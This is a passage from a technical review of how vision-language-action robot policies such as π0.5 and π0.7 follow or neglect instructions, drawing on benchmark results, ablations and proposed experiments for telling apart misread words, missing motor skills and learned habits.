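| π0, trained on Bridge only | 100 / 68.1 | 91.3 / 66.3 | 99.0 / 60.8 | 99.3 / 58.0 |
| Magma | 96.5 / 29.2 | 96.5 / 24.7 | 83.0 / 21.2 | 90.6 / 27.1 |
| SpatialVLA | 100 / 39.6 | 100 / 29.2 | 93.8 / 20.8 | 52.1 / 29.2 |
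| Octo Base | 74.7 / 8.3 | 35.1 / 2.4 | 21.5 / 0.7 | 53.1 / 5.2 |

The four policies built on vision-language models nearly always approached the right object in a new pairing, while Octo Base rarely did. This supports the view that pretraining helps a robot choose the right target. Completing the task was much harder, even on the original tasks, so the new pairings don't explain most of the failures.

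Novelty also did not predict difficulty well. The policies generally grasped a Coke can, which does not appear in the Bridge data, more often than a carrot, which is common there. Changing only the destination could alter the grasp rate by up to 40%, although the robot had to pick up the same object in the same way. Fang and colleagues interpret this as a brittle coupling between planning and movement. It is also evidence that the policies do not fully separate the parts of a goal, because changing the destination disturbed a grasping skill that should have carried over.

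When an instruction was reworded with a different verb, SpatialVLA approached the correct object about half as often, even though the object's name was unchanged. After π0 was fine-tuned on paraphrased instructions, a new verb no longer lowered its approach rate, but its success rate still dropped from 56.6% to 45.1%.

Neither the grounding rate nor the approach rate can show whether a policy understood the verb. All the reworded verbs also describe putting one thing on another, so these results provide no evidence about new movements.

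### New pairings and new categories in MESA

*MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) is a simulated benchmark designed so that a policy has to use its instruction even on the training tasks. Each scene contains several familiar objects and destinations that the robot could combine, and no two demonstrations share a scene. The single-arm training set has 7,000 demonstrations of 70 tasks. Separate tests introduce new examples of familiar objects, new combinations of familiar subtasks, or object categories absent from that training set.

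Besides the success rate *S*, the researchers measure *D*, the rate at which the robot completes some other feasible task instead. They define the language-following rate as

*L* = *S* / (*S* + *D*),

the share of completed tasks that were the requested one. The formula also gives *D* when *S* and *L* are known. For π0.5, the published rates imply roughly the following outcomes.

| π0.5, single arm (%) | Requested task | Another task | Neither | Language-following rate |
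|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 62.8 | 8.9 | 28.3 | 87.6 |
| New examples of familiar objects | 55.4 | 16.6 | 28.0 | 76.9 |
| New combinations | 46.7 | 10.6 | 42.7 | 81.5 |
| New categories | 26.4 | 33.5 | 40.1 | 44.1 |

With new combinations, π0.5 completed the wrong task hardly more often than in training. When it failed, it usually completed no task, which could reflect poor control, especially since some of these tasks had more steps. With new categories, it completed the wrong task more often than the right one, so it could evidently control the robot well enough to complete a task but often selected the wrong one.

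A new noun is easier for the arm, which can usually reuse a practiced movement, but the policy still has to connect the word to an object it has never handled. In a crowded scene, this can be harder than combining familiar words in a new way. π0 and GR00T-N1.6 also follow language more often on new combinations (65.5% and 56.2%) than on new categories (33.1% and 42.5%).

On the two-armed version of the benchmark, Wilcox and colleagues let GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose language model, control the arms through simple commands without training on it. The model handled pick-and-place tasks reasonably well, but succeeded in only 26.5% of tasks that passed an object between the arms and 13.1% of those with moving parts such as doors. On new object categories, however, it succeeded in 52.4% of trials, compared with 18.6% for π0.5, so it could find unfamiliar objects despite its difficulty with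 some movements. It had only 10 trials per task instead of 50, but the gap is large.

Adding demonstrations of 736 tasks that reused the training verbs with other objects did not improve π0 or π0.5 on new categories. *MESA* also leaves the question of new verbs open, because its new combinations rearrange subtasks that the robot has already practiced.

### MAESTRO's changed verbs and objects

*MAESTRO* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares VLAs with a very different kind of robot controller on a real arm, including when the verb changes. The controller, also called MAESTRO, uses a vision-language model to write short programs that call separate tools for finding objects, planning grasps and calculating rotations. The researchers tested it on eight tabletop tasks. Each task had one original setting and four variations, which were based on Gao and colleagues' taxonomy and changed verbs,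 objects, appearances and positions.

Progress scores range from 0 to 100, with partial credit for steps such as approaching and grasping. The Gemini Robotics Agent in the table uses the same vision-language model as MAESTRO but has only basic tools.

| Average progress over five settings | π0-FAST | π0.5 | Gemini Robotics Agent | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an item in a bowl | 74.0 | 70.0 | 83.6 | 98.0 |
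| Fold a towel | 47.0 | 70.0 | 29.0 | 68.0 |
| Hang a mug on a holder | 59.0 | 80.0 | 46.0 | 69.0 |
| Rotate a cube, purple side up | 23.0 | 30.0 | 52.0 | 88.0 |
| Cut a banana with a knife | 29.6 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 92.0 |
| Open a cabinet | 5.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 68.0 |

The VLAs did best at placing, folding and hanging, and poorly at rotating, cutting and opening. MAESTRO's scores show that the arm could make the required movements. But a variation could change the wording, objects and setting together, so the averages can't isolate the effect of the verb. "Open" and "cut" are common words, and the VLAs' training data may have included some of these actions.

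One variation reversed the action by asking the robot to unfold the towel. π0.5's average and standard error for the towel task imply that it scored at least about 42 points in every setting. In the unfolding test, approaching the corner earned 30 points and lifting it earned 60, so π0.5 got beyond the approach. This doesn't establish that it understood "unfold", since folding also begins by lifting a corner.

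On the cabinet task, a lack of skill is easy to mistake for a failure to understand the instruction. π0.5 scored zero in four of the five settings, although approaching the cabinet earned 10 points. The Gemini Robotics Agent did no better, and Shi and colleagues report that this agent planned well but couldn't locate the handle or grasp it from above, so π0.5's scores don't prove that it ignored the instruction. In another experiment, they removed MAESTRO's geometry tools, and progress on rotating the cube fell from 88.0 to 42.5. The system still had the same vision-language model to interpret "rotate", but it was worse at working out the movement.

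### Which measurement can separate the two explanations

A failure on a new verb counts against instruction following only if there is separate evidence that the robot can perform the action. Otherwise, the robot may never have learned the movement. Gao and colleagues have this evidence for the reworded pot and plate tasks, because the policies succeeded with the original wording. Hou and Zhao have it for a new pairing, because π0.5 reliably put a bowl on the stove in one set of scenes but never did so in another.

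"Rotate knife clockwise" is different, because one success in 15 trials is little evidence that the policies could turn the knife reliably. In the failed trials, the robot may have understood the request but been unable to carry it out, or it may have put the knife on the plate as usual. The published counts include only successes, so they don't show which happened.

The approach and grounding rates can't show whether a model follows new verbs or pairings, because they only measure whether the robot goes for the right object. The language-following rate is better because it would count a knife placed on the plate as completing a different task. But it excludes trials in which the robot completes no task, which are common when the action is difficult.

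A more direct measurement would begin once the gripper holds the correct object. The experimenter would record whether the robot then starts the requested action, starts the familiar one, or does neither. They would also give the original instruction in the same scene, to check that the new verb changes what the robot does after the grasp. To make sure the robot has the necessary skill, it should first practice the requested action on a similar object, such as rotating a spoon before being tested with the knife. If it still carried the knife to the plate, that would count as a failure to follow the instruction, whereas if it began to turn the knife and dropped it, that would count as a failure of motor control.

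## Whether broader training ends instruction neglect

Most of the failures described so far come from policies fine-tuned on scenes with one task each. Without such fine-tuning, π0.5 often picked up the object that a user named, even in unfamiliar kitchens. This suggests that narrow training data cause the neglect, and that more varied recordings, richer labels and better protection of the pretrained model could remove it. Lian and colleagues similarly attribute the small gap on RoboCasa between their models with and without text to the close resemblance between training and test scenes. But neglect may persist wherever the data favor one task in a scene, however varied the rest of the data are.

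Training on a large dataset does not guarantee that a policy will follow instructions in every scene. Suppose 99% of the scenes in a dataset appear with four equally common instructions, and 1% appear with only one. On average, the scene leaves 1.98 bits of uncertainty about the instruction, so a policy has to use the text to fit the data. But in the 1% of scenes with only one instruction, the policy can ignore the text without increasing its training loss. The hope is that a network that has learned to use instructions almost everywhere will use them in those scenes too. Testing this requires giving a broadly trained policy an instruction that contradicts what its training data always show in that scene.

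### Protecting the vision-language model

Some neglect seems to come from how developers attach the action expert. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, which develops π0 and its successors, studied this problem in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025).

An action expert starts with random weights, so its output is mostly noise early in training. Its errors during this period also change the weights of the vision-language model it is connected to. Driess and colleagues argue that this damages what the vision-language model learned from the web, including its ability to interpret instructions. In one of their examples, a person tells π0 to put a spoon in a bin, and the robot grasps a piece of trash instead.

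Their remedy, *knowledge insulation*, trains the network with two losses. The vision-language model learns to predict text and discrete action tokens, with loss L_tokens, while the action expert learns to predict continuous movements, with loss L_flow. In ordinary joint training, the weights θ of the vision-language model change according to the gradient

∇_θ L_tokens + α ∇_θ L_flow,

where α sets the importance of the second loss. Knowledge insulation removes the second term. The action expert can still read the vision-language model's activations, but its errors no longer alter the weights that produce them.

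The vision-language model also predicts action tokens because it still has to learn about robots. When the researchers froze it completely and trained only the action expert, performance fell to 0%. Web images and text evidently do not give a model all the representations it needs to control an arm.

Driess and colleagues compared training methods on real robots, with ten trials per task. In one task, a robot in an unfamiliar room had to move objects from a counter into a drawer. In another, a robot had to clear 12 objects from a table, following commands about which object to take and where to put it.

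π0, which learned from robot data and the movement loss alone, had trouble following instructions in both tasks. Training on both losses without insulation or web data also led to poor language following in the drawer task, and insulation improved it. Web data helped too. With captions and questions about pictures in the training mixture, even a model without insulation followed instructions well when clearing the table. When the researchers asked a mobile robot for objects absent from its robot data, the web data were particularly important.

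All these models learned from the same robot recordings, so redundant instructions in the recordings cannot explain the differences between them. But π0's weakness may have been partly due to incomplete training, since it needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to perform similarly on the table task.

On LIBERO-CF, OpenVLA-OFT touched the named object in fewer than 5% of trials. Driess and colleagues retrained a slightly modified version on their own data, and it followed instructions well when clearing the table, although it had the lowest overall performance of the methods they compared. Nearly the same design can therefore neglect or follow instructions depending on its training data, which is good evidence that narrow fine-tuning causes much of the neglect on LIBERO.

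Knowledge insulation does not completely remove neglect. Driess and colleagues describe their model's language following as "still far from perfect" and think correlations in the training data are probably the reason. π0.5 had part of this protection because it learned to predict action tokens before its developers added an action expert. After fine-tuning on LIBERO, it still completed the training task in most LIBERO-CF trials.

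### How π0.7 learns from richer prompts

π0.7 combines knowledge insulation with broader data and more detailed labels. It has a vision-language model of 4 billion parameters and an action expert of 860 million. Ai and colleagues trained it on demonstrations from many kinds of robot, videos of people and web data. They also used recordings that developers often discard, such as failed attempts and trials of earlier models, but left out any that came from their tests of generalization.

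Poor recordings can weaken the link a policy learns between words and actions. Suppose a person tells a robot to open a drawer, and it opens a cupboard instead. If that recording is used for training with its original instruction, the policy learns that the words don't reliably predict the action. π0.7's prompts mark such segments as mistakes. Ai and colleagues introduced these labels to keep bad recordings from lowering the robot's general performance, but the labels may also help the policy link instructions to the right actions.

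During training, a prompt can have the following parts.

| Part of the prompt | Example | How often training includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall task | "peel vegetables" | no rate reported |
| Current subtask | "pick up the peeler" | removed from 30% of the examples that have subgoal images |
| Subgoal images | what the cameras should show shortly | included in 25% of examples |
| Length of the recording, quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake | 8,000 steps, 5, no | all removed from 15% of examples, and each one separately from 5% |
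| Control mode | joint angles | always included |

The subtask text is probably the most important addition for instruction following. It changes during a recording, so it helps explain why the robot stops reaching and starts to peel. Park and colleagues pointed out that a single instruction for the whole recording cannot explain that change.

π0.7's training randomly removes parts of the prompt, which lets users leave them out later. This could also have encouraged the model to neglect instructions, as it did when Fang and colleagues randomly removed π0.5's instructions during LIBERO training. π0.7 largely avoids this problem because the roughly 7.5% of training examples that lack subtask text all include subgoal images, which still show the policy what to do.

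The quality labels make mixed data more useful. Ai and colleagues trained eight versions of the model on laundry recordings, some with the labels and some without, and gradually added worse recordings. The versions with labels kept improving, while those without could get worse. But this experiment measured how well the robot folded clothes, so it doesn't show that the labels improve instruction following.

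### Several instructions in one room

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In each of 14 scenarios, they gave the robot a sequence of three to six instructions, such as to tidy objects, open furniture or clean up a spill. The rooms were messy, so the robot could have done many sensible things other than what it was told.

π0.7 followed significantly more of the instructions than π0.5 or π0.6, the 2025 model that came between them. The researchers show the rates in a bar chart without printing the values, but describe π0.7's as high.

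A sequence of instructions is a better test than a single request. The room stays much the same while the instructions change, so a robot that always did the same task would fail most of the instructions in each scenario. However, the rate also depends on physical skill, and the new rooms had no training task that the robot might do instead of the instructed one.

Another test used simple movements on an office desk and varied the language. The researchers gave standard instructions, such as "pick up the spoon", and complex ones, such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate".

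All three models succeeded with the standard instructions, which included putting the spoon to the left of the fork and putting it to the right. The image alone cannot show which side the user wants. After fine-tuning on LIBERO, π0.5 had failed all 260 of Hou and Zhao's trials with a new destination. The desk tests and the LIBERO simulations differ in many ways, but the contrast fits the view that narrow fine-tuning suppresses an ability π0.5 otherwise has.

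π0.7 did significantly better than the older models on the complex instructions. The improvement must come mostly from interpreting the request, because a spoon is no harder to grip when the user calls it "the object I would use to eat soup". π0.7 did even better when a second model supplied subgoal images.

### Asking for the reverse of a habit

Two further experiments test most directly whether broad training ends neglect, because their instructions contradict patterns in π0.7's training data. In the table-clearing recordings, trash goes into a trash bin and dishes go into a dish bin. The researchers asked the robot to put the trash in the dish bin and the dishes in the trash bin. For another task, they had recorded food being moved from a fridge to a microwave, but never the reverse. They asked the robot to move the food from the microwave to the fridge.

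π0.5 and π0.6 struggled with both requests, and π0.7 did significantly better. This is stronger evidence than the tests in new rooms, since the robot had a habit to overcome.

But the scores measure partial progress, so a robot can earn many of the points without doing what the user asked. Applying the published scoring rules to hypothetical behaviors gives these results.

| Request | What the robot does | Score |
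|---|---|---|
| Trash into the dish bin, dishes into the trash | Sorts everything as usual | 0 of 12 |
| | Puts everything into the dish bin | 5 of 12 |
| | Puts everything into the trash | 7 of 12 |
| Food from microwave to fridge | Opens and closes both doors but leaves the food | 4 of 6 |
| | Also takes the food out, but doesn't put it in the fridge | 5 of 6 |

In the table-clearing test, the usual behavior scores zero, so a score well above 7 would be strong evidence that the robot followed the reversed instruction. The microwave test is much less clear because four of its six points are for opening and closing doors, which the familiar task also requires. A robot could therefore score 67% without moving the food.

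Ai and colleagues found that generated subgoal images were also critical for success in the microwave test. The second model, which produces these images, is based on BAGEL, a 14-billion-parameter system for generating and editing pictures. It receives the current camera images and the subtask text, and generates pictures of the scene as it should look once the subtask is complete. π0.7 then has to find the movements that lead from the current view to the generated one. The second model generates new images whenever the subtask changes, or after four seconds.

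In effect, the image generator turned the words into a picture, and the robot policy followed the picture. Ai and colleagues credit the generator's training on web images. Its training task may also have helped, because collections of image edits presumably contain many different requests for similar pictures, and a model that ignored the text would do badly on them. π0.7 needed the text much less to learn from the recordings of fridges and microwaves.

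The complete system can therefore follow an instruction that π0.7 handles poorly from text alone. That may be all that matters to someone using the robot, but very broad training had not made π0.7's response to words alone strong enough to overcome this habit reliably. The table-clearing test better supports the hopeful view, because the researchers single out only the microwave test as needing generated images.

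### What counts as an unseen task

Ai and colleagues report success rates that are often above 90% on tasks from the training data, and between 60% and 80% on unseen tasks or combinations of task and robot. The lower range is impressive for tasks without dedicated demonstrations, but it includes some cases in which only the robot was new, so it does not measure instruction following.

π0.7 folded shirts with two large UR5e arms in 80% of trials when it received subgoal images, although the researchers had no laundry recordings from that robot. Ten experienced human operators, who were also folding a shirt with this robot for the first time, succeeded in 80.6%. This is good evidence that a skill can transfer between robots, but it tells us little about new instructions because folding a shirt was a familiar task.

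Some of the short tasks are more relevant because they combine an action and an object that the developers had not deliberately recorded together. π0.7 pressed down a French press plunger, scooped rice into a cooker, spun a desk fan and wiped a pair of headphones. It did these tasks about as well from text alone as with subgoal images.

The researchers used some of these tasks to test whether varied data help. They trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of the robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. Both versions had the same amount of data, but the one without the most varied data did significantly worse on every task. This is the best evidence that variety itself contributes to π0.7's generalization, but it does not show how. The removed recordings could have taught the robot new movements as well as the meaning of new instructions.

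On longer tasks, π0.7 often needed a person to break the request into steps. When Ai and colleagues asked it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it completed part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person guided it with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The robot could therefore perform many of the movements, and part of its difficulty was working out their order. Earlier models did very poorly with the same kind of guidance, which the researchers attribute to weaker language following.

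The researchers also used the spoken coaching steps to train a separate high-level policy, which then gave π0.7 its subtasks automatically. On five new tasks, the policy worked about as well as a human coach, without any new demonstrations of the movements.

It is hard to tell how new the air-fryer task was. After a long search of the training data, Ai and colleagues found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some clips from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. They describe these as "quite different" from the test. But The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* discusses a DROID clip in which an arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. Replacing the bottle with a sweet potato is a much smaller step than learning to use an unfamiliar appliance.

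Ai and colleagues acknowledge that, with such a large dataset, they often cannot tell whether it contains a related skill under another label. They argue that generalization means recombining familiar skills. Whether a skill is new or recombined may not matter much to a user, but it matters when judging whether π0.7 can follow an instruction unlike anything in its data. The reversed tasks are better evidence on this question because the developers knew which direction of each task had been recorded.

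### Evidence from other models

Physical Intelligence built π0.7 and also designed and ran these tests. It compared π0.7 with its own older models. Results from other groups are more mixed.

The extra tasks in Wilcox and colleagues' *MESA* did not help with new categories of object. Those tasks reused the same verbs, however, whereas the varied recordings in π0.7's data may have included new kinds of activity. How the tasks differ may therefore matter more than how many there are. The policies in Guo and colleagues' *RoboFollow* needed the instructions to do their training tasks but still handled new combinations poorly. They were trained on only 75 tasks, so much broader data might still help.

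NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 did poorly on new tasks after fine-tuning on LIBERO, so its results mostly show the effects of narrow data. Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device was trained on a much larger dataset and handled translated instructions. Translating an instruction doesn't change the requested task, so this is evidence that the model understands language better, not that it can overcome a habit.

RDT2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Tsinghua University, gets its varied training data from people instead of robots. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026, *RDT2*) built about 100 hand-held grippers and used them to record more than 10,000 hours of household tasks in over 100 homes. They first train the vision-language model to predict action tokens, mixing in some image and text data, then freeze it and train an action expert. Freezing is less of a problem for RDT2 than it was for Driess and colleagues,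 because the frozen model has already learned from the recordings.

Liu and colleagues report that RDT2 can handle unseen objects, scenes, instructions and robots at the same time, without further training. They trained models of four sizes and found that performance rose predictably as the models and the dataset grew together. Both results support the case for scale, but neither shows that more data would make a model follow its instruction when the scene strongly suggests a different action.

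Outside groups may soon be able to test this on newer models. On October 13, 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a beta service that lets users fine-tune its latest models and run them on their own robots. Fine-tuning may also bring neglect back, because a user who uploads demonstrations of one task in one kitchen would recreate the conditions in which π0.5 often ignored new requests.

A direct test would compare a broadly trained model with a copy fine-tuned on demonstrations of only one task per scene. Both would receive the same counterfactual instructions as text, without generated images, and the experimenter would record which object the robot touched and whether it completed the instructed task. If only the fine-tuned copy kept returning to the training task, narrow fine-tuning would be the main cause of the neglect. The experimenter should also give the original model a request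 that reverses a pattern in its broad training data, as in the microwave test. If it failed that request but handled others well, broader training would have made neglect less common without ending it.

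## What the results say about the instruction as a separable goal

Broader training helps robots follow more instructions, but we can't tell from a higher success rate what an instruction does inside the policy. Three hypotheses fit parts of the evidence. The instruction may set a *goal variable*, an internal quantity that specifies what the robot should bring about, while leaving the robot's perception and skills unchanged. It may instead retrieve stored movements, or it may weakly adjust a habit that the scene triggers.

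Any of these could lead a robot to pick up the butter on request in a familiar scene, but they should lead to different behavior when an experimenter changes the instruction, the objects or the timing.

| Test | Goal variable | Key to stored movements | Weak adjustment of a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank instruction | No particular task | No particular movement | The scene's usual task |
| Another request in the same scene | The requested task | The movement that went with those words in training | The usual task, perhaps with a slight drift |
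| Request that reverses the training data | The reversed task | The recorded task with the most similar wording | The recorded task |
| Named object moved | Reach to the new place | Reach to the old place | Usually a reach to the old place |
| Named object removed | No grasp, or a search | Reach to the empty place | Reach to the usual place |
| Familiar rival object removed | Little change | Little change | Many more requests carried out |
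| New request midway | Turn to the new target | The new movement, if the arm can join it from where it is | Less effect the further the old task has gone |

The predictions for a blank instruction and a missing object are loose, because even a policy with a goal variable may have a default goal and may never have learned to decline a request.

### Blank instructions and corrections midway

Blank instructions don't distinguish well between the hypotheses because unusual text can disturb a policy's movements. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every LIBERO instruction with a generic command such as "do something" and tested π0 with and without a method called Residual Affordance Steering.

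| π0 with a generic command, success rate (%) | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 29.2 | 43.4 | 30.2 | 2.2 |
| With steering | 79.0 | 96.2 | 69.4 | 5.4 |

The command was equally uninformative in both rows, so the extra successes must have depended on the scene. On LIBERO-Goal, where the scene does not identify the task, steering barely helped. So π0's low scores with uninformative text don't prove that it needs the instruction to choose a task in the other suites.

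Changing the instruction partway through a task is a sharper test, because the policy, the objects and the words stay the same and only the timing changes. In *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) told π0 and π0.5 to fetch one of two identical bowls, then changed the request to the other bowl. The policies followed the change in all 80 trials when it came at the start, but in 2 of 80 when it came 15 control steps later, although the gripper was still 20 to 40 steps from closing on the first bowl.

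*DeRail* (2026) reports a decline in performance for five policies, including two world action models. Each time the instruction changed, the researchers discarded the actions the policy had already planned and cleared its stored history, so the old instruction could affect the robot only through the situation it had already brought about. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 completed the new task in 90.0% of trials when the instruction changed at step 10 and in 34.4% when it changed at step 25.

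If a goal variable controlled the whole movement, a new instruction should still work after 15 steps. The decline fits a habit that grows stronger as the scene looks more like the middle of the old task. It could also fit stored movements, if the policy can only start a stored movement from near its beginning.

| Test | Observed outcome |
|---|---|
| Blank or generic instruction | Fang and colleagues saw OpenVLA-OFT mostly perform the usual task; in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models*, π0 mostly failed |
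| Another request in the same scene | Zhang, Li and colleagues saw OpenVLA-OFT reach to the scene's usual place and π0 to the requested object's training place; Fang and colleagues saw π0.5 attempt 81 of 120 requests on a real arm |
| Request that reverses the training data | Ai and colleagues saw π0.7 do better than older models, with generated images critical for one of two tasks |
| Named object moved | Zhang, Li and colleagues saw five of six models reach to the old place almost every time |
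| Named object removed | Zhou and colleagues saw the gripper close on nothing at the usual place |
| Familiar rival object removed | Fang and colleagues saw average success double |
| New request midway | Li and colleagues saw success fall from 80 of 80 trials to 2 of 80; *DeRail* reports lower success the later the change came |

No hypothesis fits every model. On LIBERO, OpenVLA-OFT behaves as if the scene triggers a habit, while π0 behaves as if words retrieve movements. π0.5 behaves more as if the instruction sets a goal variable, since it succeeded with a Rubik's Cube and a basketball, neither of which was in its fine-tuning data.

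### What a failure allows one to infer

Suppose a user tells a robot to put the bowl on the stove, and it puts the bowl on the plate. The robot may have misinterpreted the instruction, been unable to perform the movement, or defaulted to the task it was trained on. Its success rate would be the same in each case, so an experimenter needs other measurements to tell these causes apart.

| Measurement | Misread the words | Lacks the movement | Prefers the training task |
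|---|---|---|---|
| Same movement with a familiar instruction and scene | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| First object or place the gripper goes to | Any wrong one | The right one | The training task's |
| Same request with the familiar rival removed | Still goes wrong | Still fails | Succeeds |
| Instruction's effect on the movement amplified | No better | No better | Improves |

Trajectory retrieval counts as misreading here because the instruction affects how the robot moves but doesn't lead it to the named object. The clearest sign is that the robot grasps at the place where the requested object stood in training.

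The easiest explanation to check is that the model hadn't learned the movement. π0.5 had already learned to put a bowl on a stove when it failed to do so in LIBERO-Spatial. But Hou and Zhao recorded only whether the model completed each task, so their result can't show whether it misread the instruction or read it correctly and favored another action.

Li and colleagues' two-bowl experiment comes closer to a complete argument. The policies could fetch either bowl, and they followed the same instruction when it was given at the start, so they had not misinterpreted it. But they may never have learned to switch from one bowl to the other, because no demonstration showed a switch. When the researchers used a script to return the robot to its starting pose and then restarted the policy, π0.5 succeeded in 90.0% of trials and π0 in 83.8%. This result is consistent with the policies lacking the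 movement needed to switch, but also with a bias toward the old task.

Two experiments in *DeRail* help separate these explanations. The researchers fine-tuned a policy on the instruction "remain still" and then gave it that instruction while the robot was working. When the gripper was close to an object, the policy tended to continue the grasp. Standing still requires little skill, so the policy probably didn't fail because it lacked the required movement.

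They also amplified the instruction's effect, as Fang and colleagues had, but compared the new instruction with one for a competing task instead of with no instruction. If *a*_new and *a*_rival are the movements predicted under the two instructions, the robot carries out

*a* = *a*_new + *w*(*a*_new − *a*_rival),

where *w* is larger when the gripper is close to the demonstrated path of the competing task. If several tasks compete, the method adds a correction for each. On CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, this raised π0.5's success from 5.8% to 54.6% for changes at steps 15 to 21, without further training. The new instruction must already have been shifting the movement in a useful direction, and the arm was able to carry it out.

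For changes at steps 21 to 27, success reached only 14.2%. In Li and colleagues' tests with the two bowls, methods that changed the policy's output also helped much less than relocating the arm, and those that amplified or otherwise adjusted the instruction's effect reached at most 11.2%. When the predictions under two instructions are nearly the same, there is little to amplify, so the failure of amplification does not show whether the policy misread the words or lost their effect later in the network.

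### What a success allows one to infer

A robot that carries out a new instruction may have a goal variable, or its training may have covered similar tasks so densely that a stored movement was good enough. If a policy always uses the movement from the most similar training task, that movement will usually be wrong for a new request when the policy has trained on ten tasks, but may be close enough to succeed when it has trained on a hundred thousand. Both explanations therefore predict that success will rise with more data.

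An experimenter first has to show that the instruction mattered. *One Word, Different Action* (2026), a benchmark for real robots, tests this with two measures. *Decision invariance* is whether the robot keeps the correct action when the wording changes but the task does not. *Decision sensitivity* is whether it changes its decision when the task changes. A robot that always performs the training task would score perfectly on invariance for that task but fail on sensitivity.

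A policy that retrieves stored movements can still do well on both measures if it has a suitable movement for each instruction. The next step is to test it where the most similar stored movement is wrong, by moving the object or recombining familiar words and places. For example, GR00T-N1.6's perfect score with position words would have been misleading if the tests had not also shown its failures with color words.

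The experimenter can also vary how much the request differs from the training tasks. If success depends on training coverage, it should fall as the nearest training task becomes less similar. If the model represents the goal as a separate variable, success should stay roughly level as long as the robot can recognize the objects and perform the movements. This test requires a searchable record of the training data, and even π0.7's developers found it hard to tell which tasks were new.

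π0.7's reversed tasks partly avoid this problem, because the most similar recordings show the wrong behavior. Dense coverage could still help if other recordings showed similar objects going into similar containers.

The two explanations are also compatible. Varied training may make a network learn a goal variable, because learning a separate response for every combination of object and destination would be harder. Evidence that π0.7 needs varied data therefore doesn't count against a goal variable.

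Success on the training tasks doesn't favor any one of the hypotheses. Zhou and colleagues conclude from what the robots did after the tasks changed that LIBERO scores above 90% largely reflect rote memorization.

### Separability as a matter of degree

Li and colleagues measure how much of a requested change appears in the policy's movement. Their *transmission ratio* is

ρ = ⟨Δ, *d**⟩ / ‖*d**‖².

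Δ is the change in the predicted movement when the instruction changes, and *d** is the change needed to begin the new task. The ratio ρ counts only the part of Δ that points along *d**. If the gripper should move 10 cm further to the right and the new instruction moves the prediction 2 cm to the right, ρ is 0.2. A value of 1 means the instruction fully redirects the movement, and 0 means it has no useful effect.

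In one example with π0.5, ρ was only 0.13 after 30 steps, although the part of the network that produces actions still gave the instruction 92% of its initial attention weight. Attention weights determine how much a network draws on each part of its input, so the instruction still entered the calculation but hardly changed the result.

A policy that retrieves a stored movement can also score 1 if the requested object is where it was in training, so a high ratio does not establish that the policy has a goal variable. Separability depends on both how strongly the instruction changes the movement and whether the new movement fits the current scene.

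Whether a model follows a new instruction also depends on which part of the goal the user changes. On LIBERO-Goal, Li and colleagues asked π0.5 for either a different object or a new destination for the same object.

| π0.5, new task completed | At the start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different object | 48 of 48 | 12 of 48 | 7 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Same object, new destination | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

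At step 20, the robot usually could no longer switch to a new object, but it could always switch to a new destination. Destination changes failed only around step 80, when the arm was already carrying the bowl to the old destination. A user could therefore still change one part of the goal after another part had become fixed.

Li and colleagues' explanation extends the argument about redundant instructions to moments within a single task. Let χ be the robot's current situation, including its recent motion, and suppose that every demonstration passing through χ has the same instruction, *g*(χ). A policy π(*a* | χ, *ℓ*) then has exactly the same training loss as π(*a* | χ, *g*(χ)), which ignores the actual instruction *ℓ* in that situation. More demonstrations with the same structure do not change this. The extreme case is a scene with only one task, where the instruction is redundant from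 the first image.

This does not determine which policy the network will learn, but it suggests that including instruction changes in the training data could help. When the researchers did this and also changed how the instruction reached π0.5's action output, the policy followed 92.1% of late changes. Training on the same data without the architectural change was significantly less effective.

Separability also varies between scenes and between moments in a task. π0 usually touched the named object in one LIBERO-CF suite and rarely did in another. *DeRail* reports that π0.5's predicted movements under four instructions almost coincided at some moments and remained distinct at others. Differences between the tasks persisted throughout the vision-language part of the network but became much weaker in the action expert.

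A goal that works only in some situations may be just a collection of learned responses. Alternatively, the policy may have a single goal variable whose effect on the arm depends on how strong the local habit is. These possibilities are hard to distinguish from behavior alone. An experimenter could copy the internal activations for "put the bowl on the stove" from a LIBERO-Goal scene into a LIBERO-Spatial scene. If the robot then took the bowl to the stove's new position, that would be good evidence for a variable that works across scenes. Grant and colleagues' successful edits mostly used activations from the same task and scene, so they do not settle the question.

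### Where the goal sits when a picture guides the arm

Ai and colleagues compare π0.7's task when it has a subgoal image to *inverse dynamics*, which means working out the action that leads from one known state to another. The policy learned this task significantly faster than it learned to predict actions without subgoal images.

An image generator now sits between the user's sentence and the policy. If the complete system follows requests that the policy handles poorly from text alone, the system has a more separable goal than the policy. Whether the robot has a separable goal may then depend on which part of the robot we consider.

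The picture also contains more than a goal, because it can show where the arm and gripper should be. Three quarters of the real subgoal images used in training came from at most four seconds ahead. The generator has therefore already identified the object and determined part of the movement. With a separable goal, the policy would do both using its existing perception and skills.

An experimenter could give π0.7 a picture showing one task and a sentence describing another. If the arm followed the picture, the sentence would have little direct control over the arm. The experimenter should also use real photographs, because a failure with a generated picture might only mean that the picture was unclear.

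Li and colleagues' remedy, Wormhole, also specifies the task through something other than words. It uses recordings of successful attempts at the new task to choose a position on the way to the requested bowl, moves the arm there, and then returns control to the unchanged policy. Success on late changes rose from 0% to 93.1% for π0 and from 1.2% to 93.1% for π0.5. The arm's position evidently strongly influenced which task the policy performed. But the policy also received the new instruction, so this result alone doesn't show that the position was enough.

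### Comparison with agents that receive no instruction

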